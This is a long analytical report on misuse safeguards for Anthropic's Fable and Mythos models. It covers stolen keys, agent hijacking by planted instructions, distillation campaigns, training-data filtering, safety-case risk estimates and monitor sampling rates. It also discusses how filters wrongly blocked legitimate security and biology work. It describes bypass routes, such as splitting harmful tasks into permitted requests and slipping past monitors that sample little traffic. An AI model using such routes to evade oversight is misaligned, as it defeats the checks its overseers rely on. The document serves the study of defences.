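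Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows how little an account may reveal about who is using it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI API keys from companies' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A reseller used another account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

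An attacker with a stolen Fable key still has to get past Fable's filters, although the real customer may get the blame. A stolen Mythos key is much more useful to an attacker because Anthropic has lifted some of the filters for the key's owner. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, and every hacking campaign in its September report used weaker Claude models. However, it can report only the misuse it detected, and attackers had less time with Fable and Mythos than with older models.

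An attacker might also hijack a vetted user's agent, rather than their account, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. In its August report, Anthropic considered this risk for agents with broad internet access and no biology filters. It judged that this route was extremely unlikely to give an attacker serious help with a weapon, partly on economic grounds. Anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for ordinary work at their owners' expense, but nobody is known to have built such a business.

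That is a reasonable argument against large-scale hijacking, but it is weaker against someone who wants one particular agent. A thief selling stolen computing needs thousands of successes at low cost, while a spy might spend months on a single company that has Mythos.

### Copying Fable through its answers

A company that distils Fable trains its own model on Fable's answers. It doesn't take Fable's weights and may never see a forbidden answer, but the new model has none of Fable's filters.

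Anthropic has linked the following campaigns to Chinese AI companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

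Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. These companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

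According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the new model at coding, hacking or biology. A transcript can contain many exchanges, but even if Xiaomi's contained 40 each, its campaign, the smallest in the table, collected enough transcripts. Alibaba's collected hundreds of times as much.

Most of these campaigns targeted Opus models, which have weaker safeguards than Fable. The evidence about Fable itself is mixed. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3 but gave up because the cybersecurity filters spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This is one of the few cases in which a real, well-funded adversary tried to get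 past Fable's filters and stopped. But Zhipu still got training data elsewhere, so the filters did more to protect Fable's particular skills than to hold back Zhipu.

Moonshot may have done better. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused it and five other Chinese companies of copying American models. Their advisory says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The White House had made a similar accusation in July, but its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did not explain how the government knew, CyberScoop reported. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

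The dates are consistent with the accusation but limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was on sale for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left about 18 days to collect answers. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude that summer, so it could have gathered several million from Fable. But it would have had to add them late in K3's training, after building most of the model from other data.

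K3 is a strong model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also reported that Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. Moonshot said K3 was still behind Fable 5 overall. Skill at building websites is weak evidence of skill at writing exploits, so these results don't show that K3 can do what Fable's filters block.

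Anthropic found in its own research that distillation from a leading model can help another model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Better general reasoning improves nearly everything a model does, including those tasks. If this is right, only the defences against distillation itself can prevent the transfer, because the cybersecurity and biology filters aren't meant to block harmless answers, such as one about accounting software.

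Fable has several defences against distillation. When a classifier flags a request as likely distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable shows users only a summary of its reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training other models. For the same reason, a small model rewrites many of the longer remarks Fable makes between tool calls. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic also asks some suspicious customers to verify their identity.

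Anthropic tested the summaries and rewriting by training models on real transcripts with and without them. The models trained on protected transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. A bug weakened the rewriting in one part of the service for a few days after Fable's launch. The August report calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, which gives it good reason to find these attacks but also some reason to stress their danger.

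The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This resembles the hidden safeguard that Anthropic dropped in June, and honest customers could object to it for the same reason. But it would work better than a visible fallback against distillers, because a company that sees the switch to Opus can discard those answers.

Distillation is the route around the filters on dangerous subjects that depends most on wide release. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public can't use. If the whole model had stayed restricted, K3's training data probably wouldn't have included many of its answers. It is less clear how much safer the world would be, since a company that couldn't use Fable could still copy Opus or another American model, as Zhipu did.

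### Removing dangerous abilities from the weights

A model that lacked a dangerous ability would be safer against all these routes, because stealing or distilling it wouldn't give anyone that ability. Developers can try to build one by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by training the finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning. They can also try to make the model tamper-resistant, so that an attacker can't easily restore what they removed.

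O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested leaving the material out of the training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and restored those it rated harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

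The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subjects when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps of 16 passages each. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with other protections.

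| Protection | What it withstood | What it failed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tamper-resistant training | A few dozen to a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning | Longer fine-tuning |
| Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects | Many attacks through prompts, including ones that supply the missing facts | Fine-tuning, even on harmless text |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning | Use of dangerous facts supplied in the prompt |
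| Filtered data and circuit breaking together | More kinds of attack than either alone | Fine-tuning combined with facts supplied in the prompt |

The 10,000 steps were cheap. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. A government that had stolen a model could spend thousands of times as much, and the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would withstand that. However, a larger model would cost more to retrain, and the attacker would also have to find enough of the right text.

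The failure with supplied facts may matter less than it appears to from the table. The researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer and found that the filtered models could use it. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. The danger is greater when the facts are scattered across hundreds of papers and the model is better than the attacker at combining them.

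The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats and found no convincing improvement over leaving the facts out of the training data. In some cases the false documents raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous subjects, perhaps because the models learned to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

Protections that suppress a model's willingness to answer have done worse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined models designed to resist hostile fine-tuning, including some meant to stop working if anyone tried it. Two attacks got harmful answers from such models without any fine-tuning, because the knowledge was still in the weights. The paper proposes a training method that makes hostile fine-tuning and one of the two attacks less successful, but this method doesn't remove the knowledge either.

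Filtering looks promising for biology, where much of the danger comes from particular facts, but O'Brien and colleagues measured what small models knew, not what they could do in a laboratory. Mythos 5 also has abilities that don't depend on any obvious set of documents. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that models of its class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. A developer who removed every paper on making viruses more dangerous might still end up with a model that could work out part of how to do it.

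Hacking ability would be even harder to remove, because a model that can fix flaws in code can usually find them too, as Amazon's test of Fable showed. A developer could leave collections of exploits and guides to writing them out of the training data, but much of Fable's hacking ability probably comes from its ability to read code closely, which it would still need to be worth buying.

Filtering training data also makes it harder to give different users different abilities. Anthropic can give a vetted biologist more of Fable's abilities by lifting a safeguard around the model, but if those abilities were missing from the weights, it would have to train and maintain a second model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which everyone uses the filtered model and only trusted users can connect it to a database of sensitive research. Someone who stole the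 weights would not get the database. This could work for facts about pathogens, which a model can look up, but a database is a poor substitute for the skill of writing exploits.

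## What the layer costs legitimate users

As long as Fable's weights contain the skill of writing exploits, Anthropic has to screen everyone's requests for it, and almost everyone it screens is honest. Even an accurate filter therefore stops mostly innocent people. If 100 of a hypothetical million sessions are malicious, a filter with 99% recall and 1% false positives is right about one block in 100:

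share of blocks that are correct = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

With the same 100 attackers and the same 99% recall, a lower false-positive rate gives these results:

| False-positive rate | Innocent sessions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

If only 10 of the million sessions were malicious, the share in the top row would fall to 0.1%, although the classifier would be just as accurate.

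A filter can be worth having even if 99 of every 100 users it interrupts are honest. In the top row, it interrupts about 100 honest users for each attacker it stops, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an interruption does and how much an attack would have done.

### How often Fable's filters interrupt people

Anthropic reported at launch that less than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. That figure includes blocks the company intended, so the false-positive rate must have been lower. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the cybersecurity filter to stop offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and movement through a network. When the filter blocks an honest penetration tester who asks for help with either, it is working as Anthropic intended.

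The figure also counts sessions, not requests. A filter that wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, independently each time, would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 50 requests and 26% of sessions with 300. Anthropic says that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so interruptions are most likely in the work where customers have the most reason to choose Fable.

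An average also doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions are spread across users. If one session in 25 concerned security, and the filter interrupted all of those and no others, the average would be 4%. Most customers would never notice the filter, but security staff would find the product useless.

False positives rose with the July classifier, then fell. Users had already complained that the first version was too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Some thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. The software blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the benchmarking group BridgeBench, after a rerun, traced the apparent decline to the classifier, which was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

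paddo writes that, for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives and about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code. Without the starting rate, users can't tell how many remain. In the hypothetical example, a 60% cut would lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.4% and spare 6,000 people an interruption, but nearly 98% of blocks would still affect innocent users.

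Anthropic also tested the filters on real sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had judged purely defensive, and found the same pattern of fewer blocks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The test could understate how often Fable's filters interrupt customers, because they may bring longer and harder tasks to Fable than they brought to those older models.

The model's trained refusals add very little to this burden. With the production filters off, the 5.1 model refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test of 16 sensitive policy areas, and 0.34% of them when the consumer site's instructions were added.

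### The cost in benchmark scores

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a difference between their scores on ordinary work measures how much the filters lower performance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, which paddo describes as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming. Anthropic's launch page, as paddo reports it, lists scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. A footnote attributes the gap to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

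The gap of 5.1 percentage points is about 8% of the Mythos score, or three to four tasks. None of the subjects paddo lists is hacking, which suggests that the filter mistook ordinary technical work for hacking.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the two runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's explanation makes chance a less likely cause, because the company could see which tasks the filters had interrupted. But its footnote refers to earlier safeguards, so the version that customers received may have reduced performance less.

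On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task in which the filters intervened. This scoring overstates the loss to customers whose apps fall back to Opus, since Opus would complete some of those tasks. It is closer to the loss for developers who have not set up the fallback and get a refusal.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is very small, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a different test, so comparing this gap with the gap on that test doesn't show that the filters improved between September and November. The product page gives no false-positive rate for 5.2 and lists scores for both versions only on Terminal-Bench-Science.

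### Defenders, biologists and AI researchers

Security professionals reported problems as soon as Fable 5 went on sale. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. The security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for "secure code" triggered the filters. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

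These are a few people's first impressions from before the July and September changes, so they can't show how common the problem was. But they do show that the filters were blocking legitimate work. The rules Anthropic published in July list secure coding, incident response and log analysis as benign work that the classifiers are not intended to block.

The rules block some other defensive work on purpose, and some falls close to a boundary. Bug bounties are in the high-risk tier. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, but modifying or debugging it is prohibited. An analyst may have to modify a sample to make it run in a laboratory, and a classifier would have trouble distinguishing this from a criminal repairing a faulty tool.

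Professional biologists gained little from August's looser filter, because it still blocks the dual-use research that drug developers depend on. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from studying the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, and nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates. An outside biologist who gets an Opus model instead loses only the difference between the two models, which may be much less than tenfold.

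The filter on AI development affected far less traffic, but Anthropic had hidden it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics in the day before Anthropic made the filter visible included people who usually side with the company on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

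Making the filter visible probably increased false positives. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target. A company spokesperson told Goldman to expect more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. AI researchers were therefore interrupted more often, but they knew when they had received a weaker answer.

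The other filters also affect people who study AI safety. The blogger thezvi complained that nobody could ask Fable about its own system card, presumably because the card discusses hacking and biological weapons. Outside testers such as Gray Swan also have to work with the filters on.

### Who can get the filters lifted

Anthropic's remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted people or organisations a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic runs several such programmes, and OpenAI has one for cybersecurity.

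| Programme | Who it is for | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos with the cybersecurity filters lifted |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply | Advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and other models |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists who apply | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters |
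| Claude Security | All Claude Enterprise customers | A code scanner that ran on Mythos 5.1 in September |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | More precise filters or a more permissive model |

Most of these people had to wait to be vetted. When Fable 5.1 appeared in September, the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants and accepted only American organisations, according to paddo. The cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos, and Anthropic recommended Opus 5 to its members instead. By November, according to Anthropic, both programmes offered Mythos.

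A member who gets Opus 5.5 rather than Mythos 5.2 loses more capability in security than in biology. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on designing proteins that bind to a target, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. On rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. A protein designer may benefit more from having the filters lifted than from using Mythos 5.2 instead of Opus 5.5.

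Claude Security searches a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, so customers benefit from Mythos without being able to give it their own instructions. This suits a company that wants to fix its own software, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to examine a suspicious program found on a client's network.

OpenAI's programme has offered verified defenders both GPT-5.5 with more precise filters and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The programme's name suggests that it does nothing for biologists. The Context (2026) describes this programme and Anthropic's as signs of an emerging industry standard in which companies distrust users by default and approve exceptions in advance.

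That standard is hardest on people without an institution behind them. Anthropic's September card mentions vetted individuals as well as organisations, but in its November announcement Anthropic invites organisations to apply, so an independent bug-bounty hunter may not qualify. Anthropic's two verification programmes cover only security and the life sciences, so AI safety researchers have no equivalent.

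Approval may not solve the problem either. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, who claimed to be in the cybersecurity programme, said Fable was still unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another said Anthropic lifts the filters for whole organisations rather than individual users. Paddo, who collected both comments, treats them as anecdotes. If the second is right, a large company's approval would cover many employees who don't need it, and a thief could use any of their accounts to reach the less restricted model.

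### A fair price, or a handicap for defenders

Thezvi defends the broad filters on the grounds that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so without Fable users would have had only Opus. A Fable user whose work goes to Opus 5% of the time is better off than that, and anyone who dislikes the filters can still choose Opus. Anthropic had a similar reason for launching with a crude biology filter.

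The benchmark scores narrowly support this view for most customers. With its filters on, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 55.8% to 52.3%. Fable 5 scored 42.0%, so its users would have done better to switch to Opus 5 for that kind of work once it was available. Because they could switch, the filters could not leave them much worse off than before.

Critics argue that broad filters handicap defenders more than attackers, who have other tools. Several security experts argued in June that Fable was not a unique threat, CyberScoop reported. There is also evidence that better software around a weaker model can make up for its limitations. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. Another group reportedly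 matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models.

This evidence weakens both halves of the argument. If cheap models can replace Fable for attackers, they can replace it for defenders too, and the filters then do defenders little harm. The filters put defenders at a disadvantage only if attackers can switch models more easily. They often can, because a criminal can use any model, including one accessed through a stolen account or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A hospital's security team may have to use suppliers the hospital has approved, and may not be allowed to send patient data anywhere else.

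In the hypothetical million sessions, whether the filter is worth its cost depends heavily on what attackers do after being blocked. Suppose each interruption costs an honest user $10 in lost time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the 9,999 interruptions cost about $100,000. The filter is worth that if each of the 99 attackers it stops would otherwise have done at least $1,010 of damage, which is very little for a ransomware attack. But if 98 of them do the same damage with another model, the filter has prevented only one attack, and that attack would have to have caused about $100,000 of damage to justify the cost.

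Anthropic's September threat report found hacking campaigns only on its weaker models. Thezvi's side could take this as a sign that the filters kept attackers off Fable, and the defenders' side could take it as a sign that attackers don't need Fable. To decide between them, someone would have to follow attackers after they were blocked to see whether they gave up, did less damage with a weaker tool, or carried on as before.

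Defenders had the strongest case against the safeguards between June and September, when Fable blocked much of the search for flaws in source code. Weaker models could already do much of that work, so the block gave little protection and kept defenders from using the best tool. Since Fable 5.1, the main remaining restrictions are on exploits, penetration testing and compiled programs. These still hinder defenders without verification, because a working exploit is often the best way to prove that a flaw needs urgent repair. But exploit writing is also where Mythos is furthest ahead of the weaker models Anthropic tested, so attackers would find Fable hardest to replace for that work.

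## From test results to a case for release

Anthropic has published red-team hours, recall scores and block rates for Fable, but none of these figures is an estimate of harm. To justify release from test results, a developer needs a connecting argument, which engineers call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for Fable therefore doesn't cover Mythos, even though the weights are the same, because the filters and users are part of the environment.

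A developer can argue in two ways that a model poses little risk of misuse. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model could not help an attacker much even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help an attacker and shows that the safeguards will prevent this. Anthropic said at launch that, without safeguards, people could use Fable's hacking abilities to cause serious damage, so Anthropic needs a control case for hacking.

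### Turning red-team hours into risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a control case for a hypothetical developer of a hosted assistant. Three of the six work at the UK AI Security Institute. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than some threshold, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. It supports this with three claims:

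- The only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular route to harm.
- Tests put a cautious upper limit on that danger, and the developer will act within a month if the danger rises towards the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is on sale.

Experts write a set of harmful test requests that covers the steps of an attack. Each red-teamer tries to get as many requests answered as possible, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). Plotting requests answered against hours spent gives a curve for each red-teamer. The curve includes partial success, which a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out.

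Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds hours to their total. A second team sets the number of hours by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then converts hours into risk. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and could use *Q* of them per week with an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards for all *r* requests takes an extra *E(r)* weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker ends up with the same chance of success *p* as with the unguarded model, but later:

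p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can use ten a week would finish in ten weeks with an unguarded model. Suppose the attacker then has a 20% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, reaching the same 20% chance would take 40 weeks. Without any assistant, it would take 60 weeks. Now suppose 100 people try each year and differ in how long they will persist.

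| Situation | Weeks needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded assistant | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| No assistant | 60 | 2 | 0.4 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.6 successes a year, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded one. If each success did $10 million of damage, the guarded assistant would add $6 million of damage a year, and the developer would compare that figure with its threshold.

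In this example the safeguards work entirely by making people give up, since anyone who lasts 40 weeks still has a 20% chance of succeeding. The estimate therefore depends on persistence as much as on the red team's results. If 20 people rather than five kept going for 40 weeks, the guarded assistant would add 3.6 successes a year, six times as many. Red teaming can't measure how long a would-be terrorist will persist, so the developer must rely on experts' guesses.

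Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attackers send the same requests they would send to an unguarded model. Trajectory Labs instead split tasks into permitted requests to Fable 5.1 and gave the answers to a weaker model.

Because far more people attack a public product than a test version, the developer also follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, and red-teamers can look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

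To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because each novice still needed a long time to finish an attack. The simulation used example numbers, and the researchers say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

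The example therefore suits biology better than hacking. Anthropic's September threat report describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, using a Claude model weaker than Fable. A developer that needs a month to respond can limit how many such attacks happen, but it can't interrupt one under way. The example also assumes novices who work alone with less than $30,000, which hardly describes these attackers.

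Hacking can also cause harm in many more ways, so a fixed set of test requests is more likely to miss some. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. By that standard, the four exploits that Trajectory Labs built partly from Fable's permitted answers are a warning, even though a weaker model had to finish them.

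The researchers also require that red-teamers have at least as much access as real attackers, and that they own no shares in the developer and have no other reason to want the release to go ahead. Anthropic's June bounty did not meet the access requirement because participants could not use the API.

### The UK institute's five steps

Anthropic could make its case without this model of risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out a more general process. Anthropic has applied much of its guidance to Fable's cybersecurity filters.

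| Step | What the institute recommends | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes | Four tiers of request, without a figure for acceptable misuse |
| Plan | List the safeguards on the system, on access to it and on their upkeep | Descriptions of the classifiers, vetting and monitoring |
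| Evidence | Gather test results and have third parties produce or assess some of them | Results from its own tests and from outside red-teamers |
| Reassessment | Retest regularly as jailbreaks develop | New tests for Fable 5.1 and a standing bounty |
| Decision | Combine everything into a justification, show it to outsiders and publish a version of it | No full justification for hacking |

The most important gap is the missing justification. Anthropic's August risk report assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk, and ai.rud.is points out that offensive hacking is not one of them. Hacking has no chapter, no rating and no threshold in the company's main safety policy, although hacking incidents account for much of what changed in the report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thought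 the omission was odd.

Anthropic rates hacking under a separate compliance framework with two tiers. A lower-tier model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation, while an upper-tier model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. In the September card, Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says it is getting closer to the upper one. The rating describes the model's ability and doesn't estimate how much harm will get through Fable's filters.

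### A simple formula for expected harm

A rough estimate needs only three quantities:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the layer before being stopped × harm added by each success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use Fable for an attack. Each try has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filters, and Anthropic closes an account after 20 tries. Each person's chance of succeeding is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so about 20 people succeed. If each does $50,000 more damage than they could have done with other tools, the expected harm is $1 million a year. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how much each affects the expected harm.

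| Change | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm added per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Ten times as many attackers | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $10 million |
| No bans, so each person gets 1,000 tries | 1,000 | 63% | $50,000 | $32 million |
| Other tools give almost the same help | 1,000 | 2% | $500 | $10,000 |
| Each success does far more damage | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |

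The harm added by each success has the widest range of the three quantities. A 2% chance of success can rise at most fiftyfold, to 100%, while the harm added can range from almost nothing to billions. Anthropic's dispute with the government in June was largely about how much harm each success adds. In biology, one success could be so destructive that the formula gives an unacceptable answer even when the other two quantities are small.

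However, the chance of success can change much faster, because a single discovery can raise it for everybody. The formula treats the 1,000 attackers as if each had to find a separate way past the safeguards, but if a universal jailbreak spreads, most of them can use the same one.

Suppose one person finds such a jailbreak and shares it, and the number of users doubles every three days until Anthropic repairs the filters. If each user does $50,000 of extra damage, a repair after 15 days limits the damage to $1.6 million, done by 32 users. A repair after 30 days allows 1,024 users to do about $51 million of damage, 32 times as much.

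Even if the chance of such a jailbreak is only 5% a year, the expected harm is about $2.6 million if Anthropic takes 30 days to respond, more than twice the $1 million from the 20 isolated successes. This is true even though there is a 60% chance that no such jailbreak would appear in ten years. If Anthropic could always repair the filters in less than about 26 days, the isolated successes would do more harm on average.

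The doubling couldn't continue for long, since only so many people would want to use the jailbreak. But the example shows why Anthropic's severity scale gives a jailbreak more points for working on many tasks and for being easy to find. It also shows that a year with no serious misuse is weak evidence of low risk if most of the expected harm comes from a rare event.

### How quickly Anthropic notices and repairs a breach

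The response time in these examples includes the time it takes to notice a breach and repair it. Anthropic normally keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly because it needs a record of requests to notice an attack spread over many of them. The August report gives a second reason, according to ai.rud.is. Thieves sometimes use a stolen account or key to attack the customer it belongs to, and Anthropic has caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic says it logs every time a person views the stored data, does not train models on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

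Thirty days of stored conversations is enough to reconstruct a week-long hacking campaign, but it's less useful against the patient attackers in the safety case. If someone works towards a weapon for ten weeks, Anthropic never has more than about 43% of the conversations at one time, unless something suspicious leads it to keep some of them longer. It has even less to examine from customers it has exempted from the 30-day rule.

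Traffic can be kept without being reviewed. The August report gives the share of Anthropic's internal model traffic that automated monitors check. According to ai.rud.is, they check all traffic of one kind, and 0.2% and 0.02% of others. At 0.2%, monitors would have about a 2% chance of sampling any part of a ten-exchange incident, and an incident would need almost 350 exchanges for that chance to reach 50%. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

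The sampling rates show how much a company can miss if it checks only a sample. They don't measure how well Anthropic monitors Fable, because the internal monitors look for misbehaving models rather than malicious customers, and Fable's probe screens every customer request. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has repaired.

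The public record suggests that Anthropic can act quickly once it knows about a problem but sometimes takes a long time to find out. It cut off the contractors using Mythos Preview in 90 minutes, but they had already had access for about two weeks, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic found out from an outside tip. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Contractor traffic went without biology filters for eleven months, and Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

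By contrast, Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the launch, but Anthropic then took more than two weeks to train and release a new classifier. None of these cases involved a universal jailbreak. The list can include only breaches that somebody eventually noticed, so the average time to notice all breaches is probably longer.

If Anthropic took three weeks to notice the hypothetical universal jailbreak and two more to repair the filters, about 3,300 people would have it by then. If a jailbreak were posted on social media, Anthropic would probably notice it within hours. One shared in a private criminal forum might spread more slowly but could last much longer.

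Anthropic is trying to shorten both delays. It has opened a bounty on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks and said in June that it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer goes further, retraining its models on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

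Retraining Fable's classifier every day would be difficult, because each new version needs testing and can block more harmless work, as the one in June did. Anthropic could respond faster by lowering the threshold for blocking, or by sending a whole category of requests to Opus, until the new classifier was ready. Either measure would interrupt honest users more often.

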